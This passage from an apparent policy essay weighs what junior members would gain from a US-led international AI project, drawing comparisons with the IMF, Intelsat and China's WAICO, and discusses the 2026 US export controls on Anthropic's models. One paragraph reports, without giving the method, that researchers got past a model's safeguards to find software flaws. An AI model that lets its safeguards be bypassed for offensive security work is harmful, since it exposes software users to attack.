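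China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) looks at first like an AIIB for AI. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Fudan University (2026) reported that Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania were among the countries that signed two weeks later. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards project in China, counts eight later members in all, bringing the total to 37. At that point WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

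WAICO's resemblance to the AIIB is limited so far. The AIIB's founding treaty set out its capital and how members would vote. WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The most concrete offer is China's promise of 5,000 training places over five years, which could be useful to Ethiopia but is not a share in a frontier model. If WAICO ever provided such a share, its members would depend on a Chinese host instead of an American one.

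These alternatives are worth most to countries that stay out of a US-led project. A member could still run Chinese open models, but it could not help build a middle-power rival without breaking its promise.

### The export controls of June 2026

The IMF has its headquarters in Washington, but US law has little power over it. Article IX of its Articles of Agreement protects its property from seizure by any government and exempts its assets from national controls as far as its work requires. The companies that would probably build a joint project's AI have no such protection.

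On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were in the United States or abroad, and even if they worked for Anthropic. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* describes the order as a letter from the commerce secretary, issued under the Export Control Reform Act, that required a licence before any foreign national could use the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

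According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software. Anthropic found that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem. The dispute was between the US government and an American company, and the allies who lost access had no part in it.

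The order applied to citizens of all eight countries that would be junior founders in Forethought's design. Britain spent several days lobbying for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including international ones.

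Here a junior member looks most obviously worse off than at the IMF. A similar order could stop Japanese or German engineers from working on a model their governments had helped pay for. Votes on the project's board would not protect them, because the order would come from the US government. Forethought's draft treaty has no immunity clause like the IMF's. Junior members could ask for one, and it would help, but within the United States a later act of Congress can override a treaty.

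*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the reversal more hopefully, as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. That is plausible, but a successful joint project would have no comparable models to compete with. Kerry adds that the order damaged the government's plan to sell American AI abroad because it treated allies as adversaries. That damage may make the government more careful next time. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented", and one episode cannot show how often the government would impose such controls.

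The government has kept some control over who can use new models. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In August it finished a framework for reviewing advanced models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

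### How a model differs from a loan

A country that has drawn a billion dollars from the IMF keeps the money even if the board refuses the next instalment, and money from another lender would serve it just as well. A country that uses AI through a company's servers loses the use of the model as soon as the company cuts it off, and can replace it only if someone else offers one as capable.

A supplier can also give different users different versions of a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. A less open supplier could send a junior member's requests to a weaker model without telling the member.

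Money is easy to count, but even experts with good access struggle to check what an AI company is doing. In October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help its competitors. Members of a joint project would have a better claim to see such details than outsiders do, but the project would have similar reasons to keep them secret.

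Britain has one of the strongest government teams for testing AI, but its access to new models still depends on the companies. In September, Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute its new Mythos 5.1 to test before release, although similar US organisations had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency got the older Mythos 5 only after months of talks. A treaty could make such access a right, which would be a real gain for junior members with the staff to use it.

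A model is easier to share than money. An IMF loan to Pakistan leaves less money for Egypt, but Canada can use a model without taking anything from Australia except computing time. If a junior member held a complete copy of the weights and had its own machines to run them, nobody could easily cut it off from that model, so it would be more secure than any IMF borrower waiting for its next instalment. The United States would probably be very reluctant to hand over such a copy, because it could never be sure of getting it back.

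### Chips, machines and sites

The best reason to expect junior members to do better than the IMF's record suggests is that the project would need some of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. German, Japanese and South Korean companies supply other essential parts and materials. Forethought suggests that these countries could threaten to stop supplying the United States, or to supply China instead. They could also ban their citizens from working on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI.

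They might even threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI". France, Germany, Spain and Britain created Airbus partly to prevent an American monopoly in airliners, and it now has more than half the market.

Few IMF borrowers could make threats like these. The nearest equivalent at the IMF was China's ability to withhold money after the 2008 crisis, and China gained votes then. Intelsat is a closer match, because its junior members controlled the other end of every call.

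But supply-chain threats work slowly. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, the chips already in American data centres would keep running. The threat would be strongest before the project began or while it was still expanding quickly. It would also invite retaliation, since ASML's machines contain American parts. Kerry points out that no country, including the United States and China, can build AI entirely alone.

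The United States is already trying to secure its supplies through Pax Silica, an alliance it leads on AI supply chains. The alliance brings together 24 governments, including those of Japan and South Korea. Countries that promise to be reliable suppliers in one agreement will find it harder to threaten to withhold supplies in another.

Offering sites for data centres probably gives a country less leverage than supplying chipmaking machines. Forethought expects electricity to be cheaper in the United States than in most of the other founding countries, and easier to expand. New Zealand has no company comparable to ASML, so it would depend on countries like the Netherlands to bargain on its behalf.

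Forethought argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because its plan asks little of the United States. The argument is reasonable for a plan that leaves the United States with 52 percent of the votes, but it gives less reason to think that junior members could use chips to win a larger share. The Netherlands and Japan had this leverage when their citizens lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and neither is known to have used it.

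### Does staying in show that members value the IMF?

The BRICS complained about their votes for years, but none left the IMF. Most of today's members joined after its founding and could see when they joined that the United States had a veto. A defender of junior membership can fairly argue that governments would not join and stay if membership were worthless to them.

Staying in the IMF is weak evidence by itself that a country thinks it is worth supporting, because a country that might need an emergency loan has few other places to go. Lending the IMF extra money is better evidence, since no member has to do it. Most of the countries with separate loan agreements have extended them, even without gaining votes, so they evidently thought the IMF was worth supporting, even if some disliked how it was run.

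The same test would reveal less in a joint AI project. If leaving meant losing access to chips and AI-related trade, members would probably stay however the project treated them. Their decision to join would be more informative, if they could still refuse without losing much.

### What one family of institutions can prove

The IMF and the World Bank amount to little more than one case, because the same governments founded them together, with the same dominant member and similar voting rules.

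The 2010 reform shows that one country's legislature can delay an agreement for years after most other members have accepted it, even when the agreement leaves that country's veto intact. A single case cannot show how often this would happen elsewhere. Dominant members also do not always hold on to their power. In Intelsat, the United States gave up both its majority and its veto within nine years.

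The IMF's record is most useful where junior members of a joint AI project would be in a weaker position than emerging economies were at the IMF. Emerging economies could wait and could found their own banks, yet they gained few votes. Countries with neither option would be unlikely to do better by the same kind of bargaining. This reasoning does not extend to countries that supply essential machinery, because the IMF has never depended on a borrower in that way. Intelsat, which needed its members' ground stations every day, is a better but imperfect guide for them, because a chip factory can keep using a lithography machine for years after buying it.
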